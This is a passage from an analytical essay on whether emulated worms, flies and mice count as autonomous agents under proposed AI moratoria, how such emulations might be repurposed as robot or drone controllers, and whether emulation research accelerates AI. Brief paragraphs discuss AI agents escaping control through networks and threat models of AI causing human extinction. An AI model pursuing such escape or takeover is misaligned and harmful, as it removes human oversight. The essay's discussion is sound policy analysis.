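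5. A moratorium therefore covers embodied emulations.

One working sensory channel is enough to form a loop between sensing and action. Eon's fly has such a loop through taste, though vision barely affects its behaviour. When the fly walks, the taste cues it receives change, and those cues affect where it walks next. OpenWorm's model has no such loop. Researchers can test whether a loop matters by breaking it. When Minnick and colleagues replayed their fly's leg commands with its senses off, the fly found almost nothing.

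Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point to empowerment, a system's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs, as a possible measure of the loop. It runs from 0 to 1, and is close to 0 for a system that can only observe. Nobody seems to have calculated it for an emulated animal. The first premise is therefore true of some models and false of others, and researchers can check it for each one.

Another objection to the claim that no person chooses each action is that people chose so much in advance. Eon's team chose the fly's readout by hand and used trained walking controllers. Russell and Norvig say that a program that looks up its responses in a fixed table has no autonomy, even if each response depends on everything the program has perceived. A brain model with frozen connections is similar because the same history of inputs always leads to the same response, apart from any random noise.

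However, choosing a rule in advance is different from choosing each action. Waymo's engineers designed the car's software, but the car still drives itself. Real insects also rely heavily on built-in behaviour. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that carries a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The second premise is therefore true in the everyday sense of autonomy, but models that cannot learn have no autonomy in the stronger sense.

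Barandiaran and colleagues would reject the third premise. They conclude that a loop between sensing and acting is too weak a condition for agency, and that modellers shouldn't treat a system as an agent if the only norms it satisfies are imposed from outside. The best reply is that treaty drafters can define a term to suit their purpose, and a broad definition is harder to evade. But a definition that includes thermostats can't justify a prohibition by itself. The drafters would need a second test to pick out the dangerous agents, and that test would determine what the treaty prohibits.

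The fourth premise is the weakest. The draft by Scher and colleagues is aimed at superintelligence and would let anyone run a worm or fly emulation, whether or not the emulation counts as AI. The restrictions in Miotti's treaty depend mainly on computing power.

The argument shows that Eon's fly is an autonomous agent in the everyday sense, but not that a moratorium would cover it. A defender could reply that agency is the reason for a halt even when the rules use a different measure. Scher and colleagues offer some support for this reply, writing that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that "don't remain passive tools". But they add that these systems would be capable enough to disempower humanity permanently, which no emulated worm or fly could do.

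### Seven cases

A thermostat meets the thin definition, including Franklin and Graesser's extra conditions. It senses the temperature, switches the heater on or off and later senses the result, though it doesn't learn. It isn't an agent by the biological definition, because its maker assembled it and gave it a purpose, and a cold room doesn't harm it. *Agents Situated in Environments* similarly notes that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer.

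On the graded scales, the thermostat has an efficacy of 3 because it has a limited effect on a physical environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same grade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a computer. They present their efficacy grades as rough guidance, and this strange result shows how imprecise the grades are.

Suppose researchers record the activity of a fly's output neurons and play the recording into a simulated body. The body might walk, stop and groom so convincingly that a viewer couldn't tell the replay from a live simulation. But if someone moved the food, the body would still walk to where the food used to be. Russell and Norvig similarly call a clock a "degenerate agent" because it acts but perceives nothing. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, the replay isn't an agent.

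A video can't establish that a simulated animal is an agent. Someone has to change the animal's surroundings and see whether its behaviour changes too. Barandiaran and colleagues go further and argue that evidence about a system's internal organisation is stronger than evidence from its behaviour alone.

Eon's fly would respond if the taste cues moved, so it meets the thin definition. It fails the biological one, most clearly on norms. Eating changes nothing inside the virtual fly, which is never hungry and cannot starve. The neurons that control feeding evolved in animals that needed food, but Eon copied them into a fly that doesn't need any. On the graded scales, the fly's autonomy is perhaps 3, like AlphaGo's, because people start and stop it but don't direct it in between. Each of its other grades is about 1.

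A trained fly body with no copied brain can do more than Eon's fly. Eon Systems mentions, but didn't use, a whole-body fly model by Vaxenburg and colleagues that can both walk and fly. Its controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, follow high-level steering signals. If a person sends the signals, the body is operated by remote control. But if a short script sends them in response to simulated food and dust, the script and the body together meet the thin definition, just as Eon's fly does. Being an agent in this sense doesn't depend on having a copied brain.

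The biological definition also excludes the trained body. Barandiaran and colleagues rule out systems that merely optimise a function fixed from outside, and a reward set by a programmer is such a function.

BAAIWorm shows the difference between the two definitions most clearly. It follows a chemical to its source, and its movement changes the concentration it senses next. A bacterium that swims towards food does much the same without neurons, and it is Barandiaran and colleagues' standard example of an agent because it needs the food. BAAIWorm has 136 carefully modelled neurons, but it has nothing to gain or lose by reaching its target.

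Adding hunger and learning to a fly model would make it harder to classify. No published fly model appears to have both, although Minnick and colleagues' model learned to avoid an odour. Learning would give the fly some autonomy in Russell and Norvig's stronger sense, because its own experience would partly determine its behaviour.

The effect of hunger depends on how a programmer adds it. The simplest way is to use a number that rises with time, falls when the fly eats and makes sugar more attractive as it rises. The fly would behave more realistically, but its simulated neurons would keep working however hungry it got. Alternatively, the programmer could add a store of energy that the neurons need in order to fire and that eating refills. A fly that didn't eat would gradually lose its neural activity. Feeding would then help maintain the processes that produce feeding, which is close to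 what Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent.

A critic could say that the programmer wrote this rule, and that electricity keeps the simulation running whether or not the fly eats. A defender could answer that evolution shaped a real fly's needs, and that the definition concerns how processes depend on each other, not how that dependence arose. *Defining Agency* doesn't settle this dispute, but it suggests that researchers can use computer models to explore parts of the definition even if the models don't fully meet it.

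Learning might provide norms without any simulated need for food. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that a system could act to maintain its habits and the patterns of brain activity behind them, instead of its metabolism. If a fly's habits strengthened with use and faded with disuse, acting on a habit would help preserve it. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues called this possibility almost unexplored, and none of the embodied models described so far was designed to test it.

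A mouse emulation with hunger and learning would raise the same dispute in a more complex form. If it were faithful, thirst, fear and curiosity would also change its behaviour, and it would have to balance them when, for example, deciding whether to cross an open space to reach food. It would meet the thin definition and have considerable autonomy in the stronger sense. Its goal complexity might be 2 or 3, depending on whether it could work through intermediate steps to reach a reward, which is still below a Waymo car's 4.

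The table's grades for the seven cases are estimates based on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's descriptions, because they didn't grade any of these cases themselves. Autonomy is especially hard to grade in simple systems. A thermostat performs only one task, which suggests level 1, but it needs less supervision than AlphaGo. The generality scale also fits animals poorly because it is based on human cognitive tasks.

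| System | Senses and acts on what it senses | Learns from its own experience | Has norms of its own | Autonomy / efficacy / goal complexity / generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | 1–3 / 3 / 1 / 1 |
| Replayed neural activity | No | No | No | Not an agent |
| Eon's fly | Yes | No | No | 3 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Trained fly body, steered by a script | Yes | Not after training | No | 3 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
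| BAAIWorm | Yes | No | No | 1–3 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Fly with hunger and learning | Yes | Yes | Disputed | 3–4 / 1 / 2 / 1–2 |
| Mouse with hunger and learning | Yes | Yes | Disputed | 4 / 1–2 / 2–3 / 2 |

### Acting in a simulator, a robot or a network

These verdicts assume that moving a simulated leg counts as acting. One could object that a simulated fly doesn't really walk, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Brustoloni's 1991 definition, which Franklin and Graesser quote, would support this objection because it requires purposeful action "in the real world" and so excludes all software.

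Russell and Norvig take the opposite view, that what matters is the complexity of the relationship between an agent's behaviour, perceptions and goals. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in a physical environment, but the lighting never changes and the robot only has to accept or reject each part. A program that flies a detailed simulation of a Boeing 747 has a much harder job.

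The comparison with the storm fits eating better than steering. Eating is partly chemical, since sugar has to enter a body and nourish it. Nothing in Eon's simulation does this, so the virtual fly can't really eat. Steering is a relationship between what a system senses and where it goes, and this relationship can exist in a simulated arena. A virtual fly can therefore really steer, just as AlphaGo makes real moves in Go without physical stones.

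Franklin and Graesser argue that a system is an agent only relative to an environment. For example, a robot whose only sensors are cameras isn't an agent in a dark room. Eon's fly is an agent in its simulated arena, where it can steer, but not in the room where the computer is, because it senses nothing there and can affect the room only through people who watch the screen.

If engineers connected the fly's brain model to a wheeled robot, the model wouldn't have to change. The neurons that turn the simulated body could turn the wheels, given a new rule for converting their activity into movement. The fly's efficacy grade would rise from 1 to 3, and its other grades could stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile can change when someone gives it new tools or puts it in a new environment.

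Researchers can pause a simulation or return it to an earlier state, but they can't undo a collision between a robot and a person. A brain model controlling a robot would also have to run in real time, completing each of Eon's 15-millisecond steps within about 15 milliseconds.

Moving the emulation to a robot could also remove the fly's agency. Eon's fly finds food by taste, so on a robot without chemical sensors it would receive no useful signals and could not steer towards anything. With the right sensors, a robot that had to find a charger might come closer to the biological definition than the simulated fly does, because its behaviour would help keep it running. But its parts would still not produce or repair each other as a bacterium's do.

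Connecting the same brain model to a network could give it wider effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry them out. A fly's output neurons don't produce words or code, so a programmer would have to assign them a meaning, such as "sell" for a left turn. The fly could then trade real money, although nothing in its brain relates to markets. It might cause losses, as might any program that placed arbitrary orders, and whoever connected it would be responsible.

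More capable agents could use a network to escape control. Franklin and Graesser noted in 1996 that a user might be unable to call back an agent that moved between machines on the internet. An emulated fly or mouse could not copy itself to another computer unless someone built that ability into the software around it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents confined to a simulation may need only basic controls, but they note that some safety researchers worry that highly capable agents could get out. This worry would apply to a human emulation, which might understand the computer it was running on.

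### The kind of agency that matters to a moratorium

Scher and colleagues describe how AI could cause human extinction either deliberately, for example to stop people building competing AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that took no account of human survival. In either case, the AI would need to carry out long plans, cope with many kinds of problem and affect the physical world despite human opposition, which would require high grades on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. A high grade for autonomy alone is little evidence of such a danger, because an emulated fly and a thermostat can both run without supervision.

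The biological definition is a poor guide to this danger. Under it, a bacterium is an agent, but an AI that optimises a reward set by its developers is not, however capable it becomes. Scher and colleagues worry most about AI produced by training, which a moratorium based on this definition could fail to cover. Whether an emulated animal has norms of its own might matter more to the separate question of whether it can suffer.

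Autonomy in the sense of learning from experience affects how often an emulation needs testing. A mouse emulation that learns may behave differently a month after inspectors approve it, so they would need to test it again even if nobody had changed its software. A model with frozen connections should respond to a repeated test as it did before, apart from random variation.

Some of the dangers that could justify a halt don't involve agency. Scher and colleagues also list cyberattacks, new biological weapons, mass surveillance and the economic effects of rapid automation, all of which people could bring about by using AI as a tool. A powerful system that only answered questions could contribute to several of these. A moratorium on "autonomous agents" might exempt that system and prohibit a virtual worm. Drafters could avoid this by basing prohibitions on what a system can do and using agency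 only to decide how closely to monitor it.

People also know roughly what an animal emulation would try to do, which is an advantage over other capable agents. According to Scher and colleagues, nobody can adjust the numbers inside a trained AI to give it a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. A faithful mouse emulation would probably want what mice want, and researchers could check its behaviour against that of living mice. This holds only while the emulation remains a faithful copy. If engineers enlarged its brain or retrained it for another job, researchers would have no living animal to compare it with.

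## Turning an animal emulation into a controller for other tasks

A faithful emulation of a fly would behave like a fly, for example by looking for sugar and cleaning its antennae, and few people need software that does this. To get other work out of it, someone would have to repurpose it, which means using the emulation, or something taken from it, to control a body or perform a task that the animal's nervous system did not evolve for.

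Engineers can connect the unchanged emulation to a new body, keep the animal's wiring but retrain the numbers that determine how signals pass through it, or discard the wiring and borrow only a principle of its design. Researchers have tried all three approaches with worms or insects, and the third has produced the most useful results.

### An unchanged brain in a new body

The best-known example is a Lego robot from 2014, which its makers described that year in O'Reilly Media's *BioCoder #5*. They ran 302 copies of a small program, one for each neuron of the worm *C. elegans*. Each copy held a list of the neurons it connected to and the number of connections to each. If neuron A had three synapses onto neuron B, A sent B a value of 3 whenever it fired. The robot's sensors stimulated chosen sensory neurons. The makers combined the worm's muscle activity into two signals, one for the left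 motor and one for the right.

The robot stopped when something stimulated its "nose". It moved forward or back when someone touched its front or rear sensors, and moved forward when its food sensor was active. Smithsonian Magazine reported that nobody had programmed these reactions, although the makers had simplified the thresholds at which neurons fire. The makers concluded that wiring alone can produce behaviour, at least in simpler animals.

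The robot is weak evidence for that conclusion. Its makers did not train the network, but they chose which sensor drove which neuron and which muscles drove which motor. A worm crawls by bending its body in waves, and a two-motor robot has no equivalent movement. A few lines of ordinary code could produce the same reactions, and only a comparison with scrambled wiring could show that the worm's wiring mattered.

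The untrained fly model of Minnick and colleagues passed the scrambling test, but it controlled a simulated fly, the body its wiring evolved for. Even in that body, one steering neuron caused turns in the wrong direction. Controlling a wheeled robot or a drone would create many more chances for such mistakes, and without training, someone would have to find and correct each one by hand. No transplant described so far seems to do a useful job that simple software couldn't.

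### A fly's wiring with retrained numbers

Training lets engineers repair a bad interface without understanding it. They keep the connections between neurons the same, and an algorithm adjusts the network's other parameters until it performs the task.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, applied this method to a simulated fly. Its network, flyGNN, passes signals repeatedly along the connections of the FlyWire connectome. Once trained, it made the fly start walking, walk straight and turn. In 2026, Jin and colleagues presented a successor, FlyGM, which also controls flight, and compared it with several other networks.

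When FlyGM walks, it receives 1,253 measurements of the body and its surroundings, including joint angles, forces and two small camera images. An encoder compresses these into 32 numbers and sends them to the sensory neurons. Signals then spread through the connectome in four rounds, and a decoder turns the activity of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder, a shared rule for updating neurons and a set of numbers describing each neuron. The connection strengths come from synapse counts and stay fixed during training.

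FlyGM first learned by imitating an ordinary neural network that already controlled the same body, then improved through reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues gave their comparison networks the same training and measured how far the fly's orientation strayed from the intended one.

| Network | Error walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in a sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0° | 8.3° |
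| FlyGM with all connections equally strong | 4.9° | 11.0° |
| Rewired fly connectome, each neuron keeping its number of connections | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random network with as many neurons and connections | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network with more parameters | 6.8° | 13.9° |

The real wiring did best, but the comparison with the rewired network is not entirely fair. FlyGM's connections had measured strengths and signs, whereas those of the rewired and random networks were all equally strong. The version of FlyGM with equally strong connections is a better match, and it still beat the rewired network, though its lead in the sharp turn was about half as large.

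Jin and colleagues also compared FlyGM with five standard types of graph network, the best of which earned less than half of FlyGM's reward. Each had to fit into the memory of one GPU, and most ended up with far fewer numbers per neuron than FlyGM. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the efficient use of memory than about the value of a fly's wiring. FlyGM needs more memory and more time per step than an ordinary layered network.

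Training can make a brain model a more useful controller but a less reliable guide to the animal. In FlyGM, Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, the setting that disrupted the bitter-taste response in the 2024 brain model. FlyGM still walks well, probably because training compensates for such errors.

FLYNN, another network with a fly's wiring, steers a robot. Wang and Chen (2026) trained it in a simulator to navigate by sight. It performed about as well as hand-designed networks with similar numbers of parameters, and it handled unfamiliar scenes and loss of vision better.

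In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) gave FLYNN a simulated laser scanner that measures distances to obstacles, and fed its readings into 37 neurons that sense vibrations of the bristles on a fly's head. Their version has about 138,600 neurons and 3.7 million connections, and training adjusts the connections themselves. The network learned by imitating a conventional path-planning program, then had to cross a 14-metre arena with 20 obstacles.

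With both cameras and the scanner working, the robot reached its goal in 96.6% of trials using the fly network. It did so in 85% to 87% of trials using two standard image-recognition networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet, and in 89% using a "small-world" network, which has mostly local connections and a few long ones. All of them had roughly four to six million parameters. Without any vision, the fly network succeeded 65% of the time and the best of the others 57%. When the arena had unfamiliar textures, the fly network succeeded 58% of the time, the small-world network 7% and the image networks zero. When only the left camera failed, MobileNet did better than the fly network, 85% to 73%.

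The results with unfamiliar textures are striking, especially because the image networks were trained with failing sensors and the fly network was not. But Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each model only once, and for different lengths of time. When they retrained the original FLYNN design, it succeeded with unfamiliar textures 29% of the time, compared with about 42% in Wang and Chen's tests. The two teams tested it differently, but that 13-point gap is larger than the fly network's eight-point lead with full vision. The small-world network also differs from a fly's brain in too many ways to tell which feature of the wiring helps.

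Stricter comparisons have sometimes removed the advantage. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a model of 45,669 neurons from the fly's visual system to detect the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, its error was 0.51, against 0.70 for a random network. But both networks started with parameters trained on the real wiring, and the gap disappeared when they started without them.

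Dhiman trained for no more than ten steps, so differences could have emerged later. The more carefully rewired networks also kept at least two-thirds of the real connections, because the procedure made only about one swap for every six connections. The study shows that an unfair start can create an apparent advantage, but it doesn't rule out that a fly's wiring can help. The objection about an unfair start doesn't obviously apply to FlyGM, whose comparison networks had the same training.

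A smaller circuit gave an equally uncertain result. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* summarises an earlier study that trained a 434-neuron model of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. The model with the real wiring held a heading more accurately than 24 of 30 rewired versions, which is too few to establish an advantage. In one test of tracking turns, all 30 rewired versions did better than the real wiring.

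In Park's evolved foraging agents, the real wiring did about as well on average as networks that kept its sensory and motor connections but scrambled everything between them. When Park rewired the real connectome so that smell neurons connected directly to the neurons that command movement, the agents' final fitness rose in all ten runs. Someone who wanted only a good forager would make that change. Direct connections like these may not help with every task, since Jin's rewired networks probably had them too and still walked worse than FlyGM.

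These experiments suggest that a fly's wiring helps a network control a fly's body. It may also help a robot whose sensors fail, but the evidence comes from few training runs. Nobody has shown that this wiring is a better starting point for tasks in general.

Training can also connect fly-like networks to bodies very different from a fly's. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao et al., 2026) tested a network of 3,609 units, labelled after neurons in a male fly, on a simulated human-shaped robot. The robot completed 61 of 63 combinations of terrain, speed and starting angle with this network, and 62 with a reference controller that received measurements of the terrain. When the researchers erased the network's internal state before every step, the robot failed within 1.3 seconds each time.

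It is unclear how much of this success depends on fly wiring. The branch meant to carry depth vision to the legs was silent throughout, so the robot walked without seeing the ground. The engineered input has more than twice as many connections as the fly-labelled core. The available records don't describe how the core's wiring was extracted from the connectome or trained, and the team didn't compare it with a scrambled version. The experiment shows that a trained network with fly labels can make a robot walk on two legs, which ordinary trained networks already do.

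### Borrowing a design principle

In 2020 Mathias Lechner and colleagues kept a car in its lane with a network that had 19 control neurons. They arranged these neurons in layers, following a worm's path from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to motor neurons, but did not copy particular worm cells. They set the connection strengths by training the network on recordings of human drivers.

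The 19 neurons were only part of the system. A conventional image-processing network first reduced each camera picture to a few features, and the whole system had about 75,000 trainable parameters. That is still small for a driving network, and Lechner's team reported that it steered more steadily than larger ones when they added noise to the images.

Lechner and several collaborators later founded Liquid AI. Its main products are compact general-purpose AI models rather than worm-like steering circuits, and they rely heavily on standard components such as convolution and attention.

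Related continuous-time networks have also been developed for drones. They account for the time between measurements, which matters when sensors deliver data irregularly. In *LNN-Fly*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one to steer a drone around obstacles. They note that controllers trained in simulators often get worse at avoiding obstacles after deployment, partly because real sensors and timing differ from the simulated ones. FlyGM and FLYNN could also perform worse outside simulators, where neither has been tested.

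The best evidence from a real machine comes from a drone that copies honeybees. Before a honeybee forages, it makes short learning flights around its hive. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes Bee-Nav, a system that uses the same strategy. The drone first makes a short flight near home, taking pictures in all directions and tracking its position by path integration (adding up its own movements). A small neural network then learns from these position estimates to judge the direction and distance of home from a picture.

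The drone can then fly far away and come straight back by path integration. Small errors accumulate, so it usually arrives near home but not exactly at it. Once it reaches the area it has learned, the network guides it home. In simulations with the real drone's level of error, that area had to cover only about 4% of the total flight area for 99% of returning drones to reach it.

A 3.4-kilobyte network guided a real drone to within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres. On windy outdoor flights of 200 to 600 metres, a 42-kilobyte network succeeded 70% of the time. By comparison, an efficient earlier system used 500 kilobytes to navigate a four-by-five-metre area. Bee-Nav's networks run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Ou and colleagues did most of the training on a laptop, though indoors the drone could also learn on board.

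Bee-Nav does not contain a bee's connectome. Ou and colleagues found that a method modelled more closely on the mushroom body, the insect brain region involved in learning, did not yet perform as well as Bee-Nav. They also had to place landmarks on the open outdoor test site, and the drone can home visually only to a place it has already learned.

*FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, 2026) borrows even less from the fly, essentially one statistic. It measures the variety of connections running up from the nerve cord and down from the brain, and derives a split of 55% to 45%. It then uses this split as a weak preference while training a simulated four-legged robot whose legs and central controller can exchange only limited information. With about 22% of the full communication, the robot scored 0.88 for following commands, against 0.93 with no limit. A general learned method for choosing messages scored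 0.44 under the same commands. That comparison supports having some preference about the split, but it doesn't test whether the fly's 55% works better than an even 50%.

### Controllers with no copied brain

Engineers can build a walking or flying machine without an animal's brain. In 2025, Vaxenburg and colleagues published the fly body that FlyGM controls, along with ordinary neural networks trained to reproduce the movements of real flies. According to Jin and colleagues, the walking network has four layers of 512 units, which works out to about 1.2 million parameters. The flight network has three layers of 256 units, or about 165,000 parameters, and corrects a wingbeat that a simple pattern generator produces.

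FlyGM was also trained to copy these controllers. The ordinary network that FlyGM beat was trained the same way, so the comparison doesn't show that FlyGM walks better than the controller it originally copied. FLYNN with the laser scanner likewise learned from a conventional planner. In both cases, the engineers had a working controller before they trained the one with a fly's wiring.

A planner may need an accurate map of the obstacles, while a network trained to imitate it can work from cameras alone, so the network can be more useful than the planner. That is a good reason to train a network, but it applies equally to networks without a fly's wiring. Using the fly's wiring is worthwhile only if it helps the network learn faster or makes it more robust, and the evidence on both points is mixed.

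### What stands in the way

An animal's nervous system is adapted to signals from a particular body, so connecting an emulation to different sensors can cause problems. For example, FLYNN uses a laser scanner, and its network learned in training to treat signals from the head bristles as distances to obstacles. In an untrained emulation, the same signals would mean that something was touching the fly's head, and the emulation might respond by grooming the head.

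The outputs are just as specialised. The neuron MN9 lifts a fly's feeding tube, and a quadcopter has no equivalent part. Steering neurons are easier to reuse, but Eon Systems points out that descending neurons work in networks rather than independently. Some of them recruit many others, so an engineer who reads only two or three may get a recognisable turn without the adjustments that make it stable.

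Someone has to build the interfaces that carry input to the emulation and turn its output into actions, and errors in them can look like errors in the emulated brain. Eon expects that reproducing a fly's broad range of behaviour will probably require additional learning, more detailed motor interfaces and more recordings from living flies. If a fly emulation still needs all this to control a fly's body, controlling a different body will take at least as much work.

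Most emulations also cannot learn a new task on their own. One fly model learned to avoid a smell, but that is much simpler than learning to inspect a bridge. Engineers can adjust the network from outside, as they did with FLYNN, but this replaces the fly's own way of learning and makes the model less faithful to the animal.

Greater fidelity could make an emulation less useful. Flies get hungry, tire, look for mates and flee from shadows. A complete emulation would do the same, so a drone controlled by one might leave its route to look for food. An engineer would want to remove these drives but keep the walking, steering and sensing, which rely on some of the same neurons.

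### What a mouse might add

The main reason to repurpose a mouse emulation is that it could learn. Mice explore unfamiliar places, remember where they found food and find another way when something blocks their path. A faithful emulation with plasticity should be able to do these things too. Its operators could train it with rewards, much as people train living mice, without adjusting its connections directly. It might find its way around a building it had never seen, whereas Bee-Nav must first learn the surroundings of its home.

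No existing model can test this. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku lacks a hippocampus, which mammals need for remembering places, and the virtual rodent has no copied brain. Even with a complete wiring map, modellers would also need to know how each type of synapse changes with experience. Without that knowledge, they could reproduce a mouse's moment-to-moment activity well and still get its learning wrong.

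A mouse emulation would also have to compete with ordinary AI. *An Efficient Insect-inspired Approach for Visual Point-goal Navigation* (2026) cites a trained agent that reportedly achieved perfect performance on the Habitat navigation task, in which a simulated robot must reach a given point using mainly a front-facing camera. Navigation alone would therefore not justify the expense of emulating a mouse. The emulation might still learn unfamiliar tasks in fewer attempts, but that is a guess based on living mice. No one will be able to test it until the 2030s at the earliest, and ordinary controllers will probably have improved by then.

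The hardware is a more certain problem. A mouse emulation would probably need more than 20 million times as much memory as Bee-Nav's larger network. A small robot could not carry the necessary chips and would have to communicate with a data centre by radio. Researchers might instead work out how the mouse learns and build that method into a smaller network, but they would then be borrowing a principle rather than using the emulation itself, and the method might be useful far beyond robots.

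### Small autonomous drones

The most realistic misuse of this work is in small autonomous drones. Many drones depend on a radio link or satellite positioning, and defenders can jam both. A drone that navigates with its own camera and motion sensors is harder to stop. Ou and colleagues developed Bee-Nav for small robots that leave home to do a job and return, but navigating this way could also help someone smuggle goods, spy on people or carry out an attack.

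Military interest in insect brains is plausible. AFCEA, a US association for defence communications and electronics, has covered models of the fly's visual system as a possible source of better algorithms for robot movement.

Bee-Nav alone would be of limited use to an attacker, because it guides a drone back to a known place and doesn't search for anything. The missing abilities, such as recognising objects, come from ordinary machine learning. An emulated fly would add little, because an attacker would first have to solve all the interface problems, and smaller, better-tested controllers already exist. The emulation might fit on board, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reconfigurable chip. It could also make a drone more tolerant of damaged cameras, if FLYNN's results hold outside the simulator.

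Limits on computing would not cover any of this. Even by a generous estimate, training the laser-scanning FLYNN used less than a ten-millionth of the computing at the draft agreement's threshold for monitoring. A ban on animal emulations would not cover Bee-Nav, which contains no emulation, or any conventionally trained drone. Rules on weapons, drone sales and the use of airspace could cover all of these machines, whatever their controllers are based on.

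## Whether animal emulation research would speed up general AI

Emulation research could help AI developers even if nobody finished an emulation. Animals learn from far less experience than today's AI needs, and a team that discovered how animals do this might publish a method that works just as well in ordinary software. Laboratories with no interest in AI could then undermine a moratorium by publishing their results.

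A post on two internet forums turns this worry into a general argument. Its author would welcome a finished human emulation but thinks research towards one is harmful by default. The argument is about human intelligence, so it applies to worms, flies and mice to very different degrees.

### The partial-emulation argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can emulate a whole human brain without first producing partial emulations, which are working models of some part or function of a brain.
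2. A partial emulation that represents real progress will capture some of what makes brains intelligent.
3. AI developers will take up whatever they can use.
4. Faster AI development makes human extinction more likely, and only a complete human emulation would be valuable enough to make up for that.
5. Emulation research therefore does harm unless it succeeds completely, which is unlikely.

The author uses "partial emulation" very broadly, to include both an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron and the tools and knowledge needed to make one. Some parts of a brain are much harder to measure than others, and scanners and cell models improve gradually, so it is hard to believe, though possible to imagine, that a project would learn nothing for years and then get a complete brain all at once.

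A team might try to avoid the problem by working in secret until it had a whole human emulation. The author doubts that such a large project could stay secret for that long. A team could also copy the brain without trying to understand it, and publish nothing if it failed. But a method that can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece of cortex first, and knowledge of the method would tend to spread as people changed jobs.

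Other people have been more hopeful about copying a brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, associates that hope with David Dalrymple, who once tried to emulate the worm, and the economist Robin Hanson. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* gives one reason for it, citing the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's hypothesis that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell that behave in distinct ways. If so, a team could measure each type once and apply the results throughout the brain. But a catalogue of how those types behave would itself be a partial emulation in the author's sense.

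Partial emulations will almost certainly come first, largely because the term covers so much. For the same reason, they are probably not all dangerous. BAAIWorm, for example, includes detailed models of five worm neurons that its makers checked against recordings, and it is hard to see how an AI company would use those models.

An emulation that reproduced a brain's electrical activity but not the lasting changes behind learning might behave like a person for a second or half a minute, but it could not form new concepts or long-term memories. The author concedes that it would probably be about as useful as a modern language model, which developers already have. The argument therefore depends mostly on emulations that learn.

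The claim about harm also depends on the author's beliefs that superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity and that an emulated person could improve their own mind and then prevent this. On this view, solving from 5% to 95% of the problems would be bad, and solving nearly all of them would be very good. Someone who rejects either belief could accept that emulation research speeds up AI without agreeing that it does harm on balance.

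### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Emulation teams lack data on most of what neurons do, but they can make up for this by training the missing parts until the whole model performs well. The author objects that finding an algorithm that works is much easier than finding the one the brain uses. Researchers can readily measure whether a model does something useful, but they have few ways to measure whether it does so the same way a brain does. Each round of training is therefore likely to make the model more capable but little or no more faithful to the brain.

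The author imagines an emulation that matches a person for about 30 seconds and then drifts, because an artificial learning rule has replaced the human one. It would be a capable mind that became steadily less human. The team that built it would also have shown AI developers how to combine parts copied from a brain with trained parts.

Work on flies and worms supports the point about fidelity. FlyGM walks well even though it treats glutamate as excitatory, and BAAIWorm finds its target even though some of its synapses may be excitatory where a real worm's are inhibitory.

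But neither model gave AI a new ability. FlyGM learned to walk by imitating an ordinary neural network that could already walk. The author's warning would come true only if the copied part contributed something that training alone could not, and nobody has found such a thing in a worm or a fly.

Zanichelli and colleagues would rather infer what a neuron does from its structure. Their main example is a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. The forum author replies that strength is only one electrical property. Holler's result doesn't show how a synapse changes over the following hours, so a team that wanted its emulation to learn would still be tempted to train that part.

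### Worms and flies

AI developers would learn very little directly from a worm emulation. Worms can learn simple associations, but ordinary software has been able to learn the same kind for decades. A perfect emulation might transform the study of worms without providing any ideas for improving a language model.

The 2024 fly brain model reveals almost nothing about learning because its connections never change. Researchers can use it to identify which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, but not to explain how the wiring arose. Evolution and development built most of the wiring, and experience adjusted the rest. Researchers can't separate these causes from a map of the adult brain alone, or work out the rules by which experience changes connections.

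Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly learns only because they added a learning rule, which they could not have worked out from the wiring. The fly kept odours apart only once fewer cells responded to each, but AI researchers have long known that such sparse activity helps keep memories separate.

The indirect route, through methods that transfer to mammals, matters more. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to develop a method of predicting a neuron's behaviour from its structure in small animals and then apply it to mammals. By the forum author's definition, that method would count as progress towards partial emulations of the human brain. Worm and fly research would then have contributed something to whatever scientists later learned about mammals by using the method. The size of that contribution is hard to estimate, because scientists would first have to retrain and check the method on mammalian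 neurons, and the discovery would come from that work.

### A mouse cortex that learns

Unlike the worm and the fly, the mouse has a cortex. Byrnes thinks the cortex, along with the thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, runs large-scale learning algorithms. He also thinks the cortex works in much the same way throughout. If he is right and mouse cortex resembles human cortex, someone who understood a small piece of mouse cortex would understand a good deal about how people learn.

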